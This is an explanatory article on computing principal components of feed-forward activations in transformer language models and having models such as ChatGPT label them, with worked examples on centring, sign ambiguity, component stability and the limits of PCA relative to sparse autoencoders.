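# Principal components of feed-forward activations in language models and their automatic labelling by ChatGPT

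## Feed-forward layers and the idea of labelling their directions

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and its designers do not give those numbers meanings in advance. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. One approach starts with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method dating from 1901, to find the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. A second, stronger language model then receives passages of text on which one of those directions is highly active, and writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Researchers have used ChatGPT and its successors to write such descriptions since 2023.

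In the standard design, feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights in each block of a language model.

### What a feed-forward layer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds to the residual stream twice. Attention adds information from other positions, and the feed-forward layer (FFN, also MLP for "multilayer perceptron") adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

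The classic feed-forward layer is

FFN(x) = W_down σ(W_up x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The matrix W_up maps it from d numbers to a longer hidden vector of d_ff numbers, σ applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and W_down maps the result back to d numbers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives 4d as the typical value of d_ff. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model studied in much of the labelling work, has d = 1,600 and d_ff = 6,400.

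A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector, and its activation is the number that coordinate takes for a given token. Write a for the whole hidden vector after σ, and w_j for column j of W_down. Then the formula becomes

FFN(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + b₂

so each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use exactly this picture when they treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

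Llama-style models use a gated variant, usually SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and σ is the Swish function, σ(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)), which is close to g for large positive g and close to zero for large negative g. Each neuron now has a gate value g and an input value u, and its activation is σ(g)·u. If u = −2, the activation is about −5.7 when g = 3, but only about 0.07 when g = −5, because the gate is nearly closed. Activations in a gated layer can be large and positive or large and negative, whereas in the older design with σ = ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they are never negative. The two signs, which researchers call the neuron's poles, may occur on different kinds of text.

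In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the token "John" in questions about two unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its column of W_down. Someone who looked only at positive activations would miss this effect.

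"The activations of a feed-forward layer" can refer to the hidden vector before the nonlinearity (the pre-activation), the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and any gating (the post-activation), or the layer's output, which has d numbers instead of d_ff. PCA gives different components on each, so a result about one doesn't necessarily hold for another, let alone for the residual stream.

A direction is a unit vector v in one of these spaces. Its activation on a token is the dot product v·a, a weighted sum of neuron activations. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, …) gives 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Neurons, principal components and the features of sparse autoencoders (described below) are all directions, and the same labelling procedure works for each.

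The neuron axes have a special role among these directions, though, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the hidden vector before applying σ would change what the layer computes. Barez and colleagues call the neuron axes a privileged basis, and contrast them with the residual stream, where no operation singles out particular axes. PCA finds its directions without regard to the neuron axes. Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on whether single neurons are good units of analysis.

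### Why researchers looked past single neurons

Labelling neurons one at a time is difficult because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-block transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so any short label for it would have to be a list.

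The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, but three can sit 120 degrees apart. If one of the three features is active, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, so the active feature is easy to identify. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, that is, rarely active together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere much less. On this hypothesis, a single neuron looks polysemantic because it contributes to many feature directions,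 while each feature is still represented by a weighted combination of neurons.

That argument moved attention from neurons to directions. It has a gap, because the polysemantic neurons that superposition predicts can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never present together, and each of which determines the next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. No superposition is involved, and no choice of direction could separate A from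 B, since there is only one neuron. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the premise that many neurons are polysemantic, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. The essay argues that a neuron generalises outwards from one idea. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones.

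How much this shows is disputed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpreted in 2023, compared with about 70% of a random sample of 500 now, but those figures come from different tools and standards of success. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, made the same complaint about the jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also compares different models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

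Some of the disagreement is about whether to count the concepts a neuron responds to or the concepts it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap counted the latter, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older observation that one neuron fires on many unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, fires on unrelated inputs but adds the same thing each time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, likewise describes feed-forward neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

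Saying that neurons are hard to interpret no longer seems enough to justify using PCA, as it was in 2023. A principal component now has to be compared with the neurons it is made of.

### Two ways to choose the directions

A layer with thousands of neurons has infinitely many directions, so labelling them requires a way to choose a finite list. PCA finds the directions along which the activation vectors vary most, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. It returns at most as many components as the space has dimensions, ranked by the share of variance each accounts for.

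A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a list of directions dᵢ and approximates each activation vector a as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset and nearly all the strengths fᵢ are zero. There are usually more directions than neurons, and the directions need not be perpendicular. Training penalises the reconstruction error and, in the original version, the total size of the strengths.

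PCA can list at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so it must miss at least one of the three features in the plane. SAEs can list more, but they rely on features being sparse and in superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer.

### Handing the labels to a language model

Neither method produces descriptions in words. For one layer of GPT-2 XL, PCA gives up to 6,400 components, each a list of 6,400 weights, and somebody has to find out what each component responds to. The model's 48 feed-forward layers contain 307,200 neurons, and running PCA on every layer can give as many components. A person who spent five minutes on each and worked forty hours a week would need more than twelve years to get through 307,200 of them.

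Before capable language models existed, researchers drew up a list of concepts, such as parts of speech, and checked which parts of the network tracked them. Feldhus and Kopf point out that such a list can miss concepts the model has learned but nobody thought to include. A language model that writes free-text descriptions isn't limited to a fixed list. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and most later work follows their approach.

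The procedure gives names to the models involved:

- The **subject model** is the one whose activations researchers want to explain. They need access to its internals, so it is usually a smaller model or one with public weights.
- The **explainer** writes the label. It normally sees passages of text along with some indication of where the direction was active, and never handles the direction itself.
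- The **simulator** gets the label and some new text, and predicts how active the direction will be on each token. Comparing its predictions with the real activations gives the label a score.

The **label** is a short description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". The same model can serve as both explainer and simulator. The score depends on the simulator as well as the label, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns.

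A label of this kind describes what makes a direction active, which can differ from how the direction affects the model's output. For example, an automated description of when the "John" neuron activates doesn't mention John.

"ChatGPT" in the early work meant one of two OpenAI models: gpt-3.5-turbo, the cheaper one, which OpenAI offered to developers from March 2023, or GPT-4, which came out the same month. The task doesn't require either model, and newer ones now do it too. Feldhus and Kopf's list of explainer models includes GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open-weight Llama-3.1 70B. Some recent work also goes beyond a single request for a label. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons for particular safety tasks, using each neuron's most activating passages, its existing automated description and a readout of what its output vector means. Feldhus and Kopf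 report that descriptions are highly sensitive to both the prompt and the model that writes them, so findings about labels from gpt-3.5-turbo partly reflect that model.

### Where PCA stands today

Jeffrey Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow how the hidden states of a small recurrent network moved as it processed a sentence word by word. Dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes PCA, is no longer the main way to decompose language models, but it remains a common baseline. Barez and colleagues devote most of their chapter on extracting features to SAEs and related methods, and recommend PCA for small-scale settings and as a baseline.

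Their reasons are partly theoretical. A feature that matters to a model may appear only in particular contexts and so add little to the overall variance, and features that overlap or occur together can't all lie along orthogonal directions. They also cite benchmark results in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering the model. Those tests used the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 models, so they provide little direct evidence about the hidden vectors of feed-forward layers. PCA has beaten SAEs in some tests of localisation, where the task is to find the part of an activation that carries a given variable, but it generally trails simple methods that learn from labelled examples.

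Feldhus and Kopf note negative results in which SAEs fell short of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with known labels. PCA takes little compute and has an exact solution with no sparsity setting to tune, so it is a natural first method to try and a useful baseline for judging whether a more elaborate method is worth the extra compute and tuning.

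## Computing the principal components

The algebra of PCA takes a few lines, and most of the judgement goes into choosing which activation vectors to use and checking that a different sample of text gives the same components.

### The procedure

1. Choose a model, a layer and a site. The site is the vector to record: the pre-activation, the post-activation or the layer's output.
2. Run the model on a corpus and record that vector at every token. Stack the N vectors as the rows of a matrix X. It has D columns, where D is d_ff for the two hidden vectors and d for the output.
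3. Average the rows to get the mean vector μ, and subtract μ from every row.
4. Form the covariance matrix Σ = (X − μ)ᵀ(X − μ)/(N − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and entry (i, j) measures how far coordinates i and j rise and fall together.
5. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the unit vectors v that satisfy Σv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Sort them by eigenvalue, largest first. These are the principal components.
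6. To score a token with activation vector a on a component v, compute v·(a − μ).

Step 5 works because the scores along any unit vector v have variance vᵀΣv. The unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximizes this variance, and that eigenvalue is the maximum. PC2 has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to PC1, and each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the fraction of the total variance that its component explains.

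In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) apply the first five steps to feed-forward layers at intervals during training. Their code uses hooks, small functions that copy out a vector while the model computes it. One hook copies the pre-activation from the output of W_up, and another copies the post-activation from the input of W_down. They pool every token in a batch and discard word order, treating each token as a separate sample. They study only how variance is distributed, so they compute the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, whereas labelling needs both.

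The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same components and eigenvalues without forming Σ. It factors the centred matrix as X − μ = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the components, US contains the scores, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by N − 1. Barez and colleagues define PCA this way, but they store each activation vector as a column, so their components are the columns of U.

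### Two neurons by hand

Suppose a layer has two neurons with covariance matrix

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each neuron has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise together. A unit vector at angle θ to the first neuron's axis is (cos θ, sin θ), and the variance along it is 2 + sin 2θ. This is 2 along either neuron's axis, with a maximum of 3 at 45 degrees and a minimum of 1 at −45 degrees. PC1 is therefore (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 3, and PC2 is (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying by the covariance matrix Σ confirms this, since Σ(1, 1) = (3, 3) and Σ(1, −1) = (1, −1). The eigenvalues add up to 4, the neurons' total variance, so PC1 explains 75% of the variance and PC2 explains 25%.

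Now take a token whose centred activation is (2, 0), meaning that the first neuron is 2 above its average and the second is exactly at its average. Its scores are:

- on PC1, (2 × 1 + 0 × 1)/√2 = √2
- on PC2, (2 × 1 − 0 × 1)/√2 = √2

The two scores keep all the information about the token, because √2 times PC1 plus √2 times PC2 is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). Scores have a standard deviation of √3 (about 1.73) on PC1 and 1 on PC2, so √2 is an ordinary score on PC1 but a fairly high one on PC2.

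A token with centred activation (0, −2) also scores √2 on PC2. The passages that score highest on PC2 can therefore include some where the first neuron's activation is unusually high and others where the second's is unusually low, and a label for PC2 has to cover both.

### Choosing the site

The three sites differ in how many components they can have.

| Site | Numbers per token | Most components with any variance | GPT-2 XL |
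| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-activation | d_ff | d | 1,600 of 6,400 |
| Post-activation | d_ff | d_ff | 6,400 of 6,400 |
| Layer output | d | d | 1,600 of 1,600 |

The pre-activation W_up x + b₁ has d_ff coordinates but depends linearly on the d-dimensional input x, so pre-activations vary along at most d dimensions however wide the layer is. If x has covariance matrix C, the pre-activation has covariance matrix W_up C W_upᵀ. PCA of the pre-activations therefore describes the layer's input as reweighted by W_up, before the nonlinearity.

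The nonlinearity can increase the number of principal components with nonzero variance. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons have pre-activations u and −u, where u is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The pre-activation vectors (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1) lie on a line, so one component has all the variance. ReLU turns them into (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which form a triangle. PCA then finds two components, with 75% and 25% of the variance, although both activations depend only on u.

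The post-activation is the natural choice for comparing components with neurons. Each of its coordinates is one neuron's activation, so a component's weights show directly which neurons it combines.

The term "pre-activation" is ambiguous in gated layers, because two vectors exist before the gating, W_gate x and W_up x. Jha and Reagen record W_gate x as the pre-activation and the gated product as the post-activation. Under that definition, the pre-activation components of a Llama-style model are computed without W_up x.

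Principal components of the layer's output lie in the same space as the residual stream. The output's projection onto a component v is still a weighted sum of neuron activations, because v·(W_down a) equals a₁(w₁·v) + a₂(w₂·v) + …, where w_j is neuron j's output vector and w_j·v is its weight. Neurons with long output vectors have more influence on these components, and the contributions of neurons with opposed output vectors can cancel.

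The principal components of the post-activation vector also depend partly on the scale of each neuron, which is arbitrary. In a gated layer, doubling row j of W_up and halving column j of W_down leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but quadruples the variance of neuron j. This changes the result of PCA on the post-activation vector but not on the output. The same rescaling works for ReLU layers. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the length of its column in W_down before running PCA removes the arbitrariness, but PCA is then no longer applied to the raw activations.

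It also matters whether one records the output before or after the block adds it to the residual stream. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded both versions in GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B and found that attention and feed-forward outputs separate clearly in the intermediate layers. Pooling attention and feed-forward outputs before running PCA could therefore produce a leading component that merely distinguishes the two.

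### Which text, and how much

Components describe variance in the input text, so a corpus with a lot of code will tend to produce components about code. Ning and colleagues used books written before 1919, which is fine for their geometric plots but would be an odd basis for labels meant to describe a model's general behaviour.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) took a million residual-stream vectors per layer from the Pile, a mixed corpus. They ran each model on documents of up to 1,024 tokens and then picked positions at random, so every vector reflects the text that preceded it. This sampling scheme suits PCA equally well, though they used independent component analysis (ICA). ICA also starts by centring the data, but then looks for directions whose scores are as far as possible from a bell curve.

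Feeding in isolated short snippets would over-represent early positions, and position affects the result. Jha and Reagen split tokens into early, middle and late groups in a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model. With the GELU nonlinearity, the post-activations of late tokens had roughly twice as many effective dimensions as those of early tokens, while the pre-activations showed almost no difference.

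N vectors can give at most N − 1 components with nonzero variance, so N has to exceed D, preferably by a wide margin. Ning and colleagues used 131,072 tokens per model. The number needed depends on the site. When Jha and Reagen kept only a tenth of the tokens, their estimate of the effective number of dimensions was off by 4% for the pre-activation and 10% for the post-activation. When they kept a quarter, the post-activation error was larger, at 34%, so agreement between one subsample and the full data is weak evidence that the subsample is large enough.

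### Computing a wide layer

A million hidden vectors from GPT-2 XL take up 25.6 GB at four bytes per number, whereas the 6,400 × 6,400 covariance matrix takes 164 MB. There is no need to store the vectors. A program can go through the corpus once and keep three running totals: the number of tokens n, the sum s of the activation vectors, and the sum Q of the products aaᵀ. At the end,

Σ = (Q − ssᵀ/n)/(n − 1)

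The one-pass covariance formula can lose precision when a neuron's mean is large relative to its spread, because it subtracts two large, nearly equal quantities. It is safer to use double precision or to subtract a rough estimate of the mean from the activations first. In an image model with twelve feed-forward layers of width 3,072, Jha and Reagen accumulated statistics from 3.2 million vectors per layer in a single pass, using about 432 MB of extra memory in total.

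Computing the eigenvectors takes more work as layers get wider, roughly in proportion to the cube of the width. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, compared with 3,072 in GPT-2, so this step takes about a hundred times as much work. Jha and Reagen's whole calculation for GPT-2, which did not include eigenvectors, took 14.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Approximate methods that compute only the leading components are useful candidates, since nobody is going to label all 14,336, but they first need to be checked against an exact solution on a smaller layer. Jha and Reagen tried two such methods on GPT-2, each set to return 512 eigenvalues. The Lanczos method had an error of 3.6% in the effective number of dimensions of the pre-activation, and a randomised SVD had an error of 90%. Both methods discard everything after the 512th eigenvalue, so the discarded part can't explain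 the difference between their errors.

### Centring, scaling and the first token

Skipping step 3 gives directions of largest average squared size, which may have little to do with variation. Suppose the two neurons in the worked example have means 3 and −3. Without centring, the matrix that PCA analyses is approximately

[[2 + 9, 1 − 9], [1 − 9, 2 + 9]] = [[11, −8], [−8, 11]]

Without centring, the eigenvalues are 19 for (1, −1)/√2 and 3 for (1, 1)/√2. This reverses the order of the two components, so the direction with the least variance appears to account for 86% of the total. Ning and colleagues leave out centring to keep the position of the origin in their plots. Doing so for labelling would be a mistake, because the leading direction would mostly represent the layer's mean activation.

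Standardising, which divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, is more of a judgement call. If two neurons have variances of 100 and 1 and a correlation of 0.1, their covariance matrix is [[100, 1], [1, 1]], and PC1 is almost exactly the first neuron. After standardising, the matrix is [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1]], and PC1 weights both neurons equally and explains 55% of the variance. Standardising stops a few high-variance neurons from dominating the leading components, but it also gives a neuron that fires once in a hundred thousand tokens the same variance as the most active neuron in the layer. Dividing each of a component's weights by the corresponding neuron's standard deviation then gives a direction that applies to the original activations.

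Another option is to rescale each token's activation vector instead of each neuron. Liu and Han divide every vector by its length before centring, to limit the influence of a few enormous vectors. On a million GPT-2 Small vectors per layer, this raised the number of layers where their algorithm met its strict convergence test from 2 to 8 out of 12. PCA doesn't have this convergence problem, but the same outliers distort it. The rescaling discards information about how strongly the layer responded to each token, which is a loss if labels should help explain that strength.

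Many of those outliers sit at the first position of the text. Ning and colleagues found that almost any token in LLaMa-7B's vocabulary produces a very long residual-stream vector when it comes first, so the cause isn't just the special marker that opens LLaMa's inputs. They often leave the first position out of their plots. How much this helps varies by model. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that dropping the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in the middle-layer residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, while the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

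If PC1 still dominates after that, subtracting it from the data and refitting leaves the other components unchanged and in the same order, because they are perpendicular to it. One can instead start at PC2 and recompute the explained variances as shares of the remaining variance.

### Reading both ends

If v is an eigenvector of Σ, then so is −v, with the same eigenvalue. The sign the software returns is arbitrary, and refitting on slightly different data may flip it. Flipping the sign swaps a component's "most active" and least active tokens, so labelling only the top-scoring passages covers only one, arbitrarily chosen end of the component.

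The two ends of a principal component can have quite different content. For example, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply PCA to susceptibilities rather than activations, using a transformer with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. Susceptibilities measure how the loss associated with one part of the model, here an attention head, responds to a small change in the training data. The data matrix has the same form as one of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each head. On PC1, the tokens with the largest positive values were word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, while those with the largest negative values were word starts and spaces. They interpret the component as word segmentation. A label based only on the positive side, such as "ends of words and brackets", would have missed this contrast.

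The sign of a principal component is purely a convention, so it helps to choose one, for instance by flipping each component so that its most extreme scores are positive. Both ends still need reading. Liu and Han, whose ICA scores are also signed, had their annotators inspect both sides when needed. The weights fix a neuron's sign, however, so its positive and negative activations have distinct meanings, though both may be worth reading, as with the "John" neuron.

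If a component in a ReLU layer has only positive weights, tokens get the lowest possible score when all of its neurons output zero. There may be many such tokens with nothing else in common, so an explainer asked to describe them will probably invent a theme. In a gated layer, a low score can also come from neurons with strongly negative activations.

### Components that rotate between samples

When two eigenvalues are equal, PCA has no unique answer. If Σ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]], the variance is 2 in every direction, and any two perpendicular vectors will do as components. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. Suppose two samples of text from such a layer give these estimates:

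- [[2.01, 0.01], [0.01, 2.00]], where PC1 points 32 degrees above the first neuron's axis
- [[2.00, −0.02], [−0.02, 2.01]], where PC1 points 52 degrees below it

Differences in the second decimal place rotated PC1 by 84 degrees between the two samples. An explainer would receive largely different passages for PC1 in each sample and could reasonably write two unrelated labels, neither of which would state a fact about the model.

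For independent samples from a bell-shaped distribution, a standard approximation gives the typical angle, in radians, by which sampling error mixes components i and j:

√(λᵢλⱼ/N) / |λᵢ − λⱼ|

With 10,000 tokens and eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the estimated component is off by about half a degree. With eigenvalues of 1.02 and 1, the error is about 29 degrees, and reducing it to 3 degrees takes a million tokens. The error for activations is likely to be larger than the formula gives, because tokens from the same document resemble one another and a few extreme values can account for much of the variance. Thousands of small eigenvalues far down the list are close together, so their individual components may not be repeatable on any practical amount of text.

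Refitting PCA on repeated samples directly tests whether the components are stable. Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets ten times, ran PCA on each draw, and reported the mean and standard deviation of every head's weight in the leading components. They did the same for the percentage of top tokens that fit each pattern, such as word endings. They judged the variation small enough to support their interpretations. Stability was easier to achieve in their model because each layer had only eight heads, and so eight columns, and the eigenvalues were far apart. In the first layer, the top three components explained 95.3%, 1.8% and 0.7% of the variance. In a feed-forward layer with thousands of neurons, the components could vary too much between samples to support such interpretations.

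When the test is applied to activations, the draws should consist of different documents, not different tokens from the same ones, since shared documents would make the fits look more alike than they should. The components' signs need to be aligned before any averaging, or the weights of a component that flipped between draws will average out to zero. It also helps to score one fixed set of passages with the components from every draw and check how many of the top passages they share, because the explainer will be given those passages.

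For a single component, the simplest measure of agreement is |v·v′|, the absolute cosine between the versions from two draws. It is 1 if they match up to sign, and about 0.1 in the 84-degree example. A low value has two possible causes, though: the direction may have been noise, or it may have rotated within a group of components that is itself stable. Comparing the whole subspace that the first k components span tells these apart. If V and V′ hold the k components from each draw as columns, the overlap

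‖VᵀV′‖² / k

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries, is 1 for identical subspaces however the components inside them have rotated. In the 84-degree example the overlap is about 0.01 for k = 1 and exactly 1 for k = 2, trivially so, because two components fill a plane.

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/D. For ten components in a GPT-2 XL hidden layer, this is 0.0016, so even a small overlap exceeds chance. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports mean overlaps between 0.33 and 0.69 for two-dimensional subspaces in three models, where chance is on the order of 0.0001, and concludes that components may rotate while their subspace stays stable. This is plausible, but the overlaps compare subspaces learned for different categories, which is weaker evidence of repeatability than a refit on new text.

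Other measures use principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model towards a particular language, refits its steering subspace on many resamples of its data and subtracts the average sine of the principal angles from 1. All these scores treat every direction in the subspace as equally important. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids an unweighted overlap for that reason, and weights directions by how much of the signal they carry. The equivalent for PCA is to measure the share of the variance in one half of the text that the components from the other half capture, and to compare it with the most that any k components could capture.

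If a group of components passes the subspace test but its members fail individually, PCA does not determine preferred axes within that subspace. Separate labels for the components would describe directions specific to one sample of text.

Baker and colleagues separately tested whether another training run of the same model would produce similar components. They trained their model from four random starting points, and in all four runs PC2 picked out the heads that continue repeated sequences.

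### Singular vectors of the weights

Researchers also apply the SVD to a layer's weight matrices, and the results are easy to confuse with principal components. The SVD of W_up, which is computed without any text, gives the input directions that the matrix stretches most and the hidden-vector directions they map to.

If the input varied equally in every direction, PCA of the pre-activations would give the same directions as the SVD of W_up. The pre-activations have covariance W_up C W_upᵀ, where C is the input's covariance matrix, so if C were the identity, their principal components would be the left singular vectors of W_up. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose W_up multiplies one input direction by 3 and another by 1, and the inputs have variance 1 along the first and 25 along the second. The SVD ranks the first direction higher, but PCA ranks the second higher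 because the pre-activation variances are 9 and 25. The post-activations have no such special case, because the nonlinearity comes between them and W_up.

Like principal components, singular vectors of the weights have arbitrary signs and are hard to separate when their singular values are nearly equal. They have no sampling error, since the weights are fixed. But they don't show whether the model ever uses a direction, because a matrix can strongly amplify an input that rarely occurs in real text. They also come with no activating passages, so labelling them the way ChatGPT labels components still requires running the model on a corpus and projecting the activations onto them.

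## What theory says a component can recover

PCA has a mathematical guarantee about how well a few directions can reconstruct the activations, but this does not imply that any one direction corresponds to a concept.

### What PCA guarantees

Suppose a researcher replaces each activation vector a with an approximation built from only k directions. With the first k principal components, the approximation is

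â = μ + (v₁·(a − μ))v₁ + … + (vₖ·(a − μ))vₖ

The average squared distance between a and â is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, and no other choice of k directions makes it smaller. In the earlier two-neuron example, with eigenvalues of 3 and 1, keeping only PC1 leaves an average squared error of 1. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes PCA as the optimal reduced representation in this sense. By Pythagoras's theorem, the variance inside the chosen subspace and the average squared error outside it add up to the total variance, so maximising the variance inside the subspace minimises the error.

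This result determines a subspace but not the axes within it. Any k directions that span the same subspace can produce the same approximation, whether or not they are orthogonal. For example, *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* (2022) describes a learning rule whose stable solutions have the same reconstruction error as PCA but need not be orthogonal. If k equals the number of neurons, the result doesn't favor any basis, because every basis reconstructs the activations perfectly.

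PCA fixes the axes with two further conditions, that the components are perpendicular and that their scores are uncorrelated. There is no general reason to expect a model's concepts to satisfy either.

### Two features that PCA mixes

Take a layer with two neurons and two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Each is active with strength 1 on 10% of tokens, independently of the other. A variable that is 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 otherwise has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the covariance matrix is

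Σ = 0.09 (f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ) = 0.09 × [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.144 and 0.036. As unit vectors, PC1 is about (0.89, 0.45) and PC2 is about (0.45, −0.89). PC1 points along f₁ + f₂ and PC2 along f₁ − f₂, so neither component matches a single feature.

| Active features | Share of tokens | PC1 score | PC2 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 81% | −0.18 | 0 |
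| f₁ only | 9% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| f₂ only | 9% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| Both | 1% | 1.61 | 0 |

Suppose f₁ responds to legal text and f₂ to references to the 1980s. The highest scores on PC1 come from the 1% of tokens where both are active, so an explainer given only the top passages would probably write something like "court cases from the 1980s". This is much too narrow, because PC1 is above its average on 19% of tokens. If a simulator predicted 1 for exactly those court cases and 0 for everything else, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.43 with the real scores on random text. The label "legal text or references to the 1980s" would reach 0.97, but an explainer would be unlikely to write it unless it was also given less extreme passages.

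PC2 is 63 degrees away from f₁, while PC1 is only 27 degrees away. But PC2's top passages are legal text with no reference to the 1980s, so the explainer would probably write "legal text", and PCA would seem to have found f₁. The label would also score well. A perfect detector of legal text has a correlation of 0.94 with PC2 if the researcher counts negative scores as zero, and 0.71 if the researcher keeps them.

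A good label for one end of a component is therefore weak evidence that the component is a feature direction. This matters for anyone using the component to edit the model, because moving activations along PC2 both adds f₁ and subtracts f₂.

Collecting more text would not help. Because the eigenvalues differ by a factor of four, PCA would return almost the same two components from every large sample, and these components would pass the repeatability tests described above. Hope, Price and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem, with cognition and stroke in mind, in *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*. They found that neither explained variance nor replication in independent samples reliably predicted which components captured true sources of variance.

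### More features than components

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. PCA finds at most as many components as there are neurons, so it must miss some of those features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a key reason why researchers no longer consider dimensionality reduction state of the art.

PCA doesn't necessarily recover as many features as it has components, either. Consider again three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose they are independent, equally common and equally strong. If each has variance 0.09, the covariance matrix is

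0.09 × [[1.5, 0], [0, 1.5]]

The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes and might recover none of the three. If a layer spread a very large number of features evenly through its activation space, its variance would also be nearly equal in every direction, and sampling noise would largely determine its components.

PCA can also fail without superposition, as in the two-feature example, which has as many neurons as features.

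### Variance and importance

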